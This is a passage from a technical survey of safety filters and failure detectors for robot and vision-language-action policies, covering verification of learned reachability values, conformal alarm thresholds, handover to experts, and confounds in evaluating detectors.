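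Most of the difference comes from the block. In each of 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter with the separate encoder distinguished 86 percent of the pairs, and the filter on the unchanged world model distinguished none. A separate encoder can fix this problem because the camera images showed the block and the world model's own encoder had discarded that information. It cannot fix the problem with the wax, whose temperature was mostly absent from the colour images.

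The 2 percent limit hides this blind spot because it applies to the average over all unsafe actions, including the many that would hit a wall. The filter on the unchanged world model accepted 15 percent of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block.

The overlap is more useful for comparing encoders than as an absolute number. With 200 groups of latent states instead of 100, it falls to 37 percent for the separate encoder and 84 to 86 percent for the unchanged world model. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions than one decision per group, which is why the trained filters refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. Refusals also depend on how easily the classifier can learn from its input. The same kind of classifier refused 26 percent of safe actions when given the true positions of the ball and the block, more than with the separate encoder, even though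 it had all the information it needed. The results come from one maze and one world model.

### Verifying the value after training

Even with a perfect world model, the value network might be inaccurate. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, point out that a network can have a low training loss and still be far from the correct value. They train the network on both the reachability equation and approximate values from simulation. To get these values, they simulate many control sequences from a state and keep the one whose worst moment is safest. If any sequence avoids failure, the state is safe in that simulation, whatever the network outputs.

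They then use conformal prediction to correct the finished value, a form of after-the-fact verification. Lin and Bansal developed such checks in papers from 2023 and 2024. The basic method is to sample states that the network rates as safe, simulate the fallback policy from each, and raise the threshold for "safe" until failures above it are rare enough. The 2023 paper used scenario optimisation, which chooses a bound that holds for every sampled case and then calculates an upper limit on how often new cases will violate it. A single bad sample can make such a bound very cautious, so the 2024 paper allows some violations among the samples and also gives a version based on conformal prediction.

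Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, give a formula for the number of samples scenario optimisation needs:

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the allowed rate of violations, $\beta$ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong, and $d$ is the number of quantities being chosen. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.001$ and $d = 1$, this gives about 158 samples. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.01 takes ten times as many.

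The method first checks the whole region roughly, then refines the result where necessary. For the global check, it simulates pairs of drones that start close together and records how far apart they drift. It subtracts an allowance for this drift from the safety margins along each simulated flight and certifies a starting point only if the flight still passes. This excludes many safe states, so the method also runs a local check while the drone is flying. The local check draws a ball around the nearest certified boundary point and simulates flights from inside it. If any flight fails, the ball shrinks to exclude that flight's starting point, and the check repeats. The learned policy controls the drone inside certified regions, and a planner takes over elsewhere.

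In simulated races from 500 starting conditions, this combination overtook an opponent safely more often than any of the alternatives. The races tested the whole controller, not the 10 percent bound. Smith and colleagues state that the bound applies to states sampled as they were for the verification, not to the states the drone visits. The sample size also looks too small. The 158 samples bound the drift at one time step, but the global certificate requires the bounds for about 30 steps to hold at once. Setting $d = 30$ in the formula gives about 740 samples. The computation took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100 milliseconds between control steps.

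Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, give a bound that holds at every point instead of with high probability. They prove that the learned value $V_\theta$ differs from the true value $V^*$ by at most

$$\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2(T - t),$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the network's largest error at the final time $T$, when the correct value is simply the margin, and $\epsilon_2$ is the largest amount by which it violates the continuous-time reachability equation. A filter could then treat a state as safe only if its learned value exceeds this bound.

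Finding the largest error is difficult because there are infinitely many points to check. CARe uses a solver that searches for a point where the error exceeds a proposed limit and can prove that no such point exists. If the solver finds one, the network trains further on examples near it, and the search starts again. For a system with only a position and a velocity, and a network with 16 neurons, CARe first certified an error bound of 0.30. Its best bound was 0.243, which the solver took 92 minutes to prove. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the solver limits the size of the network.

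### Why a bound may not hold for the robot

| Method | What it checks | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Bansal | Whether the fallback policy stays safe from sampled states | A correct simulator |
| Smith and colleagues | How far nearby flights drift apart, and whether flights near the certified boundary succeed | A correct simulator, including the opponent's behaviour |
| Solanki and colleagues | Whether the network nearly satisfies the reachability equation everywhere | A correct formula for the dynamics |

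All three methods assume that the engineer knows how the system moves, but a latent safety filter has only a learned world model. On the slippery road, an engineer could simulate a million drives inside the world model, and the car would travel at normal speed in every one. The resulting bound would correctly describe how well the value network fits the world model, but the real car would still hit the obstacle. Simulating more drives would tighten the bound without making it apply to the real road.

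A latent guarantee applies to the real robot only with extra safety margins. Mootz and colleagues cite a result by Lutkus and colleagues (2025) that a control barrier function on latent states keeps the real system safe if it allows for the world model's largest prediction error. Related work by Mootz adds a margin for how much safety can differ between real states that share a latent state. For the pan of wax, this margin would have to cover every temperature that produces nearly the same colour image. Computing either margin requires the true state, which is usually unknown when a robot relies on a latent world model.

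An engineer can avoid this problem by calibrating on what the real robot does, as Kim and colleagues did with the rice. Their bound on accepted spills does not depend on the world model being right, because they calibrated on 50 rollouts in which the real robot spilled the rice. But the method requires those real failures, and the bound covers only the average over similar pours.

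## Setting an alarm threshold and deciding what an alarm triggers

The conformal recipe given earlier produces one threshold for the whole rollout, which works poorly when the normal level of a score changes as the task proceeds. One version of *SAFE*, for example, adds a number between 0 and 1 to its failure score at each decision, so the score rises even in successful rollouts. Suppose it rises by 0.1 per decision in successful rollouts and by 0.3 in failing ones, and the longest successes take 300 decisions. Those rollouts end with scores near 30, so a constant threshold has to be slightly higher, say 35. A failing rollout would not exceed 35 until decision 117. A threshold that starts at 5 and rises by 0.1 per decision would catch the same failure at decision 26.

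### Building a time-varying band

SAFE uses a threshold of this kind, $\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful rollouts at time step $t$ and $h_t$ is an allowance for normal variation. These thresholds form the upper edge of a time-varying conformal band. An engineer can build one from successful rollouts alone, for example as follows:

1. Split the held-out successes into two groups. Use the first group to compute the mean score $\mu_t$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each time step.
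2. For each rollout $i$ in the second group, find its most unusual moment, $D_i = \max_t\,(s_{i,t} - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$.
3. Sort these values and take the $k$-th smallest, with $k$ from the earlier recipe. Call it $q$.
4. Set the allowance to $h_t = q\,\sigma_t$.

Suppose successful rollouts have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 while the gripper approaches a mug, and an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 while the gripper closes. If $q = 2.5$, the threshold is 1.5 during the approach and 6.5 during the grasp. A score of 3 during the approach triggers an alarm. A constant threshold high enough to avoid alarms during normal grasps would miss it.

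A new successful rollout leaves the band only if its $D$ exceeds $q$, so the earlier argument about ranks applies to the whole rollout. The guarantee holds even if successive readings are strongly correlated, because each rollout contributes a single number. Splitting the data leaves fewer rollouts for setting $q$. With 100 successes, only 50 are left for the second group. For a 5 percent target, the engineer sets $q$ to the 49th smallest $D$ in that group, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/51, or 3.9 percent.

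The band works best when every rollout reaches each stage at about the same time. If some successful rollouts reach the mug two seconds late, their high readings during the grasp come while the average is still low. The limit on false alarms still holds because the calibration rollouts include such delays, but $q$ grows and the wider band misses more failures. There is also no data for setting the band after the longest successful rollout ends. *VLA-FAIL* uses a constant threshold because of these problems.

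### FAIL-Detect

SAFE's band follows FAIL-Detect, a method from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). FAIL-Detect first computes a single score from the robot's observations and actions, then compares that score with a time-varying band. Neither stage needs recorded failures.

Xu and colleagues compared several candidate scores on a range of manipulation tasks. Each score measured how unfamiliar the observations were, how smooth the motion was, or, as with STAC, how consistent successive actions were. A new unfamiliarity score, logpZO, performed best. Random network distillation, which FIPER also uses, was the other strong candidate.

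logpZO uses a flow-matching model that has learned to turn noise into embeddings of familiar observations. The detector runs this model backwards, from the current embedding to the noise that would have produced it. A familiar embedding leads back to ordinary noise, while an unfamiliar one leads to noise far from zero. In one dimension, suppose familiar embeddings follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The backward path takes an embedding of 6 to 0.5 and an embedding of 13 to 4. The score is the size of this noise, so the second embedding looks much less familiar.

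FAIL-Detect tested policies that each performed a single task. SAFE tested the same scores on VLAs and reported less favourable results. It used seven LIBERO-10 tasks for training and three new ones for testing, with a similar split on another simulator. Over four combinations of policy and simulator, logpZO's average AUROC was 0.80 on the training tasks and 0.71 on new ones. Random network distillation fell from 0.75 to 0.66. With OpenVLA, logpZO scored 0.53 on new tasks, barely better than chance. SAFE's simplest network fell only from 0.81 to 0.78, but its training data included failed rollouts as well as successful ones.

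### Raising an alarm when either signal is high

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either of two scores exceeds its threshold. The first, action chunk consistency, compares the hand positions in two successive action chunks where they overlap. It divides the average difference in each direction by the distance the new chunk covers in that direction. A mismatch of 1 cm therefore counts as 0.5 during a 2 cm movement and 0.05 during a 20 cm movement. The divisor has a minimum value so that sensor noise doesn't dominate the score when the robot is almost still.

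The score is then smoothed over time:

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat s_t,$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the latest reading. An isolated change of plan adds only a tenth of its size, but repeated changes build up.

The second score measures how far the features in the policy's last layer are from those it produced on its fine-tuning data. For position $j$ in the action chunk, with current features $f_j$, mean features $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$, the score is

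$$\max_j\,(f_j-\mu_j)^\top \Sigma_j^{-1}(f_j-\mu_j).$$

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures deviations relative to their normal spread. A deviation of 5 counts as 25 in a direction where the standard deviation is normally 1, and as 0.25 where it is normally 10. VLA-FAIL computes the features from the same starting noise every time, so that random sampling does not change them.

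The two scores tend to catch different failures. Chunk consistency detects jerky motion and repeated changes of plan. Feature distance is better at detecting a robot that keeps retrying the same action or falls back on a default movement that does not suit the situation. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

The researchers tested VLA-FAIL with two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real-robot tasks. The table gives results for π0.5 on four of these tasks, with each threshold set from 20 successful rollouts. Each cell gives the share of failures caught, then the share of successes flagged. The last column follows from the other three, because the share flagged by both scores equals the sum of their separate shares minus the share flagged by either.

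| Task | Chunk consistency | Feature distance | Either score | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 50% / 25% | 61% / 12% | 69% / 33% | 42% / 4% |
| Kitchen | 89% / 7% | 1% / 5% | 89% / 12% | 1% / 0% |
| Stack T | 35% / 0% | 53% / 0% | 66% / 0% | 22% / 0% |
| Mixer | 17% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 8% / 0% |

On Stack T and Mixer, raising an alarm when either score was high caught more failures without any false alarms. On Drawer, it caught 27 percentage points more failures than requiring both, but flagged eight times as many successes. On Kitchen, feature distance caught almost no failures, so requiring both scores would have made a good detector useless. FIPER's rule is stricter than the one in the last column because both of its scores must be high at the same time.

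These results do not show that combining the scores works better than using the best one alone. The researchers compared detectors without choosing a threshold by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures caught. Averaged over the six tasks, chunk consistency alone scored 0.83 with π0.5 and the combination scored 0.77. With X-VLA, chunk consistency and the combination both scored about 0.94. The case for combining scores is that an engineer may not know in advance which one will suit a task. On Drawer with X-VLA, for instance, chunk consistency scored 0.83 and the combination scored 0.91.

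VLA-FAIL adds little to the running time, increasing a call to X-VLA from 136 to 139 milliseconds and a call to π0.5 from 77 to 78. Preparing it takes slightly more than an hour on one GPU for the Stack T task and requires access to the fine-tuning data. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with logpZO on the same last-layer features gave similar average results but increased the preparation time to about three hours.

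### How many alarms are correct

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its false alarm rate is low. Suppose a robot makes 200 attempts a day and fails in 5 percent of them. A monitor that catches 90 percent of failures and flags 5 percent of successes will raise 9 correct alarms for the 10 failures and about 9.5 false alarms for the 190 successes, so slightly more than half of its alarms will be false.

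The result depends heavily on how often the robot fails:

| Failure rate | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 20% | 36 | 8 | 82% |
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |

A detector can therefore look much better in tests than in everyday use. In the VLA-FAIL experiments, π0.5 failed in 28 to 68 percent of rollouts, partly because the researchers deliberately included unfamiliar conditions. If a detector had the same error rates on a robot that rarely fails, a much smaller share of its alarms would be correct.

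According to SAFE, a rollout that leaves the band can be declared a failure with "nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$. This is the chance that a successful rollout stays inside the band, which is 95 percent when $\alpha$ is 5 percent. The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on the failure rate and on the share of failures the score catches, and it is 49 percent in the example.

For 90 percent of alarms to be correct on the robot that fails 5 percent of the time, the monitor could raise only one false alarm a day, a false alarm rate of about 0.5 percent. An engineer using the conformal recipe would need at least 189 successful calibration rollouts to set a threshold for that rate. The monitor would probably catch fewer failures at this higher threshold.

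Whether the extra precision is worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers. At two minutes each, the 18.5 daily alarms would take a person 37 minutes. This may be reasonable if a failure breaks a machine, but not if it only means the robot has to pick up a sock again.

### When the limit on false alarms no longer holds

The conformal guarantee covers only rollouts from the same pool as the calibration set. SAFE calibrates its band on tasks from its training set and then applies it to new tasks, which the guarantee does not cover, even where detection remains good in practice.

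A change in lighting can raise or lower the scores. If dim light makes all camera features look less familiar, a threshold on feature distance may flag most successful runs. If the scores fall instead, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures. This problem is harder to notice because no alarm prompts anyone to check.

Calibrating an alarm threshold on individual time steps as if they were independent causes trouble because successive readings are correlated. Even if they were independent, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each step would mean that 99.4 percent of successful 100-step rollouts had at least one. Correlation makes alarms cluster, so the true percentage is lower, but it can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone.

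Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a linear classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the steps just before a failure. Its AUROC was 0.972 on failed rollouts with a partly blocked camera image. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from individual steps with normal images. In the normal-image rollouts, warnings were active during only 2.6 percent of steps, but a new warning started 3.3 times per rollout on average. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA also failed in 43 of 100 rollouts with normal images in the main experiment. Still, a person who had to respond to each warning would be interrupted several times per task on average.

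A small calibration set makes the threshold unreliable even when all the assumptions hold. With 20 successes and a 5 percent target, the recipe sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores. The actual false alarm rate then has a 90 percent chance of falling between 0.3 and 14 percent. A single odd rollout can also raise the threshold so far that the monitor misses nearly every failure. VLA-FAIL gives this as the reason some methods caught few failures on some tasks. On the Blocks task with π0.5, feature distance caught only 3 percent of failures, although its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.73.

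### Matching the response to the signal

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, but stopping helps only if the robot can safely stay where it is. With the pan of wax over the hotplate, stopping would have let the wax overheat. The robot can also draw new actions from its policy, ask a question, hand control to a person or switch to a fallback policy. The choice depends on why the score is high and how much time remains.

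| Reading | Likely cause | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| One policy's samples vary, but separately trained copies agree | Several valid actions, or an unclear instruction | Continue with one action, or ask which one the user wants |
| Successive chunks keep changing | The policy has no stable plan | Pause and draw a new plan, then hand over if the changes continue |
| Copies disagree, or the features are unfamiliar | Too little relevant data | Stop if that is safe, and hand over |
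| The reachability value is close to the threshold | Failure may soon be unavoidable | Use the fallback policy at once |

Sampling new actions helps only if the policy sometimes produces a good one and the robot can recognise it. If every sample closes the gripper 3 cm beside the mug, neither drawing more samples nor asking a question would help, and the robot needs a separate check on its progress.

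A fallback policy has to work from the state in which the alarm occurs, so a reachability value is a suitable trigger for it. A human operator takes longer to respond than a fallback policy. Even an accurate alarm is too late if it calls an operator when a cart is half a second from the edge of the table.

Responses that take little time can have lower thresholds. A robot might replan at a moderate score and call a person only at a high one. Each false alarm at the lower threshold then delays the robot by a fraction of a second. The engineer should calibrate the higher threshold with replanning switched on, because a new plan changes the rest of the rollout and therefore its scores.

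### Separating unclear instructions from missing skills

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system called uncertainty-aware policy steering. The robot acts when it is confident, asks a question when the instruction is ambiguous, and requests a person's help when its policy is incapable of the task.

The policy proposes several action sequences. A world model predicts the images that would follow from each, and a vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, for example that the robot inserts the block into the back right hole. The vision-language model then answers a multiple-choice question about which outcome matches the user's instruction, with "none of the above" as one of the options.

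The system uses conformal prediction to keep every answer whose probability reaches a calibrated cut-off, rather than only the most probable one. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If one action has a probability of 0.9, it is the only answer left and the robot executes it. If the left hole has 0.55 and the right hole 0.35, both remain and the robot asks the user which one they meant. If "none of the above" has 0.85, it is the only answer left and the robot asks a person to correct its movements. The system later uses these corrections to train a small addition to the policy.

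Yuan and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences of decisions rather than on each decision separately, because each choice affects what the robot faces next. A sequence's score is 1 minus the lowest probability that the vision-language model gave to any correct answer in it. For example, if the correct answers had probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the score is 0.6. The resulting guarantee covers all the decisions in a new sequence together, provided that the sequence comes from the same pool as the calibration sequences. Scoring by the worst decision is cautious, so the robot may ask more questions than it needs to.

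In ambiguous situations, the system improved on uncalibrated policy steering by 30 percent. The vision-language model makes the judgement and the policy contributes only the candidate actions, so this result does not show that a policy's own spread can separate the three cases. The system also depends on an accurate world model, because the vision-language model could choose the right description of a predicted outcome that will not happen.

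### Handing control to an expert

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold according to how often the whole task fails, rather than how often the monitor raises a false alarm. Its system, R2-VLA, gives a VLA four relevant expert demonstrations at each decision. A small network reads the VLA's internal state and estimates how far its action is from the one an expert would take. If the estimate is at or below the threshold $\lambda$, the robot acts on its own. Otherwise, the expert chooses the action.

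To choose $\lambda$, they run the complete system from held-out starting states with each of ten candidate thresholds. They cannot reuse the same rollouts for all ten, because every handover changes what happens next. Suppose $F$ of $N$ rollouts fail at one threshold and the highest acceptable failure rate is $\epsilon$. They compute

$$p = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\epsilon) \le F\big),$$

the chance of seeing so few failures if the true rate were exactly $\epsilon$. A threshold passes if $p$ is at most 0.05 divided by 10, the number of candidates. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one that asks the expert least often. With at least 95 percent confidence, its true failure rate is then no higher than $\epsilon$.

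The test is strict enough that, for a limit of 10 percent, 50 rollouts without a failure do not pass. They give $p = 0.9^{50} = 0.0052$, just above the required 0.005, so passing takes at least 51 rollouts without a failure. Liu and colleagues reserved 20 starting states for each task, or 200 for a suite of ten tasks, so testing ten thresholds takes up to 2,000 rollouts per suite. This is practical in simulation, but a physical robot would need more than 33 hours at one minute per rollout.

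They tested R2-VLA with three VLAs on four LIBERO suites, using another trained policy as the expert. It reached the target success rate in 11 of 12 cases, and in the other it achieved 78.9 percent against a target of 80. With π0-FAST, the average results were:

| How the robot decides when to ask | Tasks completed | Decisions made by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
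| Action entropy | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| R2-VLA's learned estimate | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The comparison with random requests shows that the learned estimate identifies useful moments to ask for help. Using action entropy was nearly as successful but required more help. The expert still made about half of the decisions, and two-thirds on the long tasks, where the robot succeeded only 42.7 percent of the time. A human operator who had to supply so many actions might prefer to do the whole task.

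The bound assumes that the calibration rollouts are independent and come from the same distribution as later tasks. It also covers only the expert used in calibration, so a slower or less skilled expert could raise the failure rate. Some test results suggest that the calibration and test conditions differed. On the long tasks with the smallest VLA, the target success rate was 35 percent. For a threshold to pass, the robot had to succeed in about 44 percent of the 200 calibration rollouts, but it succeeded in 35.7 percent of the test rollouts. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, so the calibration rollouts may have been easier than the test.

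R2-VLA also adds the expert's corrections to the demonstrations that the VLA can consult. The VLA may then act differently in the same situation, so Liu and colleagues recalibrate the threshold on fresh rollouts after each update. To keep the 95 percent confidence over several updates, they divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error among the calibration rounds. With five rounds, each gets 1 percent, so a threshold must have even fewer failures to pass.

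## Testing whether a signal predicts failure

A threshold can meet its false alarm target even if the score contains no information about failure, so the score needs a test of its own. A sound test has six steps:

1. Fix the policy, including its weights, its sampling settings and the number of actions it executes before replanning.
2. Record complete rollouts, both successes and failures, under the conditions in which the monitor will work.
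3. Label when each failure began.
4. Hold out whole tasks as well as some rollouts of the training tasks.
5. Run the simplest possible detectors on the same rollouts, including a clock.
6. Report detection times and intervals along with the AUROC.

The policy has to stay fixed because the same signal can indicate opposite outcomes for different policies. *FailureSpot* trained detectors to reproduce a score that rises when successive action chunks disagree or the commanded movements are large. On new tasks, the detectors' AUROC was 0.74 with π0-FAST but 0.30 to 0.35 with π0, so a high score tended to indicate failure with π0-FAST and success with π0. When they fail, π0-FAST often swings the arm about, while π0 often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp, which produces consistent actions.

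The way researchers collect failures also matters. For its real-robot test, *SAFE* recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. Equal numbers are good for estimating an AUROC, but they don't show how often the robot normally fails, which affects how many alarms are correct. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the policy's natural failures and did not disturb the robot to provoke more. This avoids training a detector to recognise the disturbance.

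### Labelling when a failure began

Detection times from different papers are hard to compare because the papers define the start of a failure differently. Suppose a robot misses a grasp after 10 seconds, misses again after 14 and 18 seconds, and knocks the object off the table after 20. *FailureSpot* defines the start as the first clear deviation from the task, which is at 10 seconds. *SAFE* asked annotators when they would have taken over, and they waited for a few attempts when the robot repeatedly missed a grasp, which might give 18 seconds. Park and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.2 to find the first irreversible mistake or clearly unrecoverable behaviour in each video, which would probably give 20 seconds. An alarm at 15 seconds would be five seconds late by the earliest of these labels and five seconds early by the latest.

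*FailureSpot* also labels recoveries. If the robot drops a cup, picks it up and completes the task, the steps between the drop and the recovery count as failing, although the rollout counts as a success. An alarm during those steps is correct when scored by time step but false when scored by rollout.

When software can track the stages of a task, a rule can label failures instead of an annotator. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) places the failure at the earlier of two moments: the last time the robot drops the object, or the step by which a fixed share of successful rollouts had reached the stage that the failed rollout never reached. This rule makes the labels reproducible but ties them partly to elapsed time.

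Automatic labels need checking against human judgement. In Park and colleagues' study, four researchers reviewed GPT-5.2's labels for 76 failed rollouts and agreed with them in 91 percent of their ratings. However, the reviewers saw the model's mark in the video and only had to accept or reject it. The evidence would have been stronger if they had marked the failures themselves before seeing the model's mark.

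### Holding out whole tasks

A detector can get a high AUROC by learning which tasks usually fail. Suppose a robot fails in 10 percent of its attempts at one task and 90 percent at another, with equal numbers of attempts. A score equal to the task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it is the same for every rollout of a task, whatever the robot does. A VLA's hidden states depend on the instruction, so a detector that reads them can easily memorise the failure rates of the tasks in its training data. It cannot do this for tasks that were absent from that data.

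*SAFE* repeated its LIBERO-10 test on three random splits, each with seven training tasks and three new ones. *FailureSpot* used three training tasks and seven new ones. SAFE's simpler detector did worse in FailureSpot's test, where its AUROC on new tasks was 0.55 instead of 0.73 with OpenVLA, 0.70 instead of 0.80 with π0-FAST, and 0.68 instead of 0.73 with π0. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a detector trained on only three tasks has less opportunity to learn what failures have in common.

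### SAFE compared with other signals

SAFE's detectors take as input the hidden state in the VLA's last layer, just before the network turns it into an action. One detector is a two-layer network (MLP) that scores each time step separately and adds up the scores. The other is an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier steps. Either takes less than a minute to train and adds less than a millisecond per decision. By comparison, drawing ten action samples instead of one slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by a factor of 2.2.

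The idea came from plots of these hidden states. In simulation, the hidden states from π0-FAST's failed rollouts on different tasks clustered in one region, which *SAFE* calls a "failure zone". OpenVLA's failures formed several small clusters instead. On the real robot, the plots showed no visible separation between successes and failures.

The distance-based baselines in the comparison also used failed rollouts. Each baseline's score is the current hidden state's distance from those in successful rollouts minus its distance from those in failed ones. The table gives the AUROC on new tasks for each policy, followed by averages for new and training tasks. The SimplerEnv column is for a reimplementation of π0 run in simulated copies of real robot scenes.

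| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Average, new tasks | Average, training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.53 | 0.63 | – | – | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Variance of 10 samples | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of 10 clustered samples | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
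| STAC, 10 samples | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| STAC, one sample | – | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| logpZO | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Cosine distance | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| SAFE, MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Token probabilities were the weakest signal. Sampling did better, but its results depended heavily on the policy. STAC with ten samples was the best detector for π0-FAST on new tasks and slightly worse than chance for π0. SAFE had the highest average on new tasks, although it was the best in only two of the four columns. On the training tasks, it barely beat cosine distance, which requires no neural network beyond the VLA, so the evidence for training a detector comes mainly from new tasks.

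The lead on new tasks is also uncertain. With OpenVLA, the MLP beat cosine distance by 0.04, but each score had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06 across the three splits. With π0 on LIBERO, the MLP's standard deviation was 0.12 and STAC's was 0.21. Some of this variation affects every detector, because failures are easier to detect on some tasks than on others. Reporting how much the difference between two detectors varies across splits would be more informative.

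Predicting failure was much harder on the real robot. On the training tasks, the MLP had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the best distance measure. On new tasks, these fell to 0.64 and 0.60, and the single-sample version of STAC scored 0.38. *SAFE* suggests that failures in the more varied real tasks had less in common.

SAFE did less well in the conformal tests on new tasks than its AUROC values suggest. With OpenVLA on LIBERO and π0 on SimplerEnv, its false alarm rate stayed close to the target, and it balanced accuracy and speed better than the other detectors tested. On the other three benchmarks, including the real robot, it raised more false alarms than the target allowed. No baseline kept to the target on every benchmark either.

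With the target at 15 percent, the MLP caught 40 percent of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector must have relied on the starting scene, the instruction or the policy's first plan. These detections could be valuable early warnings, or the detector could have learned which tasks tend to fail. Calculating the AUROC separately for each task would help distinguish these explanations.

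In some failed runs, annotators saw nothing wrong until the last moment, and the policy was probably doing the task correctly but too slowly. *SAFE* gives these timeouts as one reason why all the detectors did poorly on some benchmarks. A longer time limit might turn such a failure into a success without changing any earlier action. An engineer should therefore report timeouts separately from other failures, because otherwise an early alarm counts as a correct detection even if a person watching would have let the robot continue.

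### A clock as a baseline

A score can separate successes from failures merely because failed rollouts last longer, as with the running totals described earlier. This is the elapsed-time confound. If successful rollouts last 200 to 240 steps and failed ones run to a limit of 500, a score that only counts steps has an AUROC of 1.

A clock can still be a useful monitor. If the robot almost always finishes within 240 steps, checking on it at step 250 is reasonable. But a clock needs no hidden states or training, so a learned detector should catch failures earlier or catch ones the clock misses.

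Rollout length also confounds scores that don't grow with time. If a noisy score has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing its threshold at each step, independently of the other steps, it flags 21 percent of the 240-step rollouts and 39 percent of the 500-step ones. The detector then seems to flag failures at nearly twice the rate it flags successes.

To remove this advantage from its LIBERO results, *SAFE* cut every rollout to the length of the shortest one for the same task before calculating the AUROC. The SimplerEnv and real-robot rollouts did not need this correction because they ran for a fixed time whether the robot succeeded or failed. The correction also removes evidence of late failures, such as an object dropped at step 260 when every rollout is cut at step 200.

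Even after the cut, a clock can do better than chance if the AUROC is computed over rollouts pooled from several tasks. Suppose the policy fails in 20 percent of rollouts on a short task cut at step 100, and in 60 percent on a long task cut at step 200. With equal numbers of rollouts from each task, the clock's AUROC is 0.71 because the policy fails more often on the longer task. Within either task it is 0.5, so computing the AUROC for each task and then averaging removes the clock's advantage.

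Park and colleagues do not describe cutting the rollouts or comparing against a clock baseline. When they calibrate their thresholds, they extend short successful rollouts by repeating the final score. If the score were simply the step count, a success that ended at step 240 would stay at 240 while a failure continued to 500, so the step count could still detect every failure. On average, their detector raises an alarm slightly before the labelled onset of failure, which comes 40 to 48 percent of the way through a failed rollout. Counting steps therefore probably does not explain the whole result, but a clock baseline would show how much it contributes.

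*FailureSpot* describes no cut or clock baseline either, and labelling individual steps does not remove the confound. If a success lasts 240 steps and a failure begins at step 200 and continues to step 500, nearly all the failing steps have higher step numbers than the normal ones. A clock would therefore have a step-level AUROC of 0.99. An engineer can remove the effect of time by comparing failing and normal steps only at the same point in the same task.

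### Learning which part of a rollout went wrong

SAFE's training labels apply to whole rollouts, so a robot that works normally for 200 steps and then drops a cup supplies 200 steps of normal behaviour labelled as failure. The MLP's loss makes this worse. If $\sigma_\tau$ is its output at step $\tau$, its score at step $t$ is $s_t = \sum_{\tau \le t}\sigma_\tau$, and for a failed rollout of $T$ steps the loss is

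$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-s_t) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T}(T-\tau+1)(1-\sigma_\tau).$$

In a 100-step failure, the first step has a weight of 100 and the last a weight of 1. The loss therefore pushes hardest for a high output at the beginning, when the robot is most likely to be behaving normally.

Park and colleagues use the same kind of labels but do not assume that every step of a failed rollout is bad. For each pair of a failed and a successful rollout, their main loss is

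$$\max\big(0,\ m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\big),$$

where $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 1, a failure whose highest score is 0.7 and a success whose highest score is 0.4 give a loss of 0.7. Training raises the peak in the failure and lowers the peak in the success, but this loss places no demand on the other steps. A second loss finds the sharpest rise in the failed rollout's score and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

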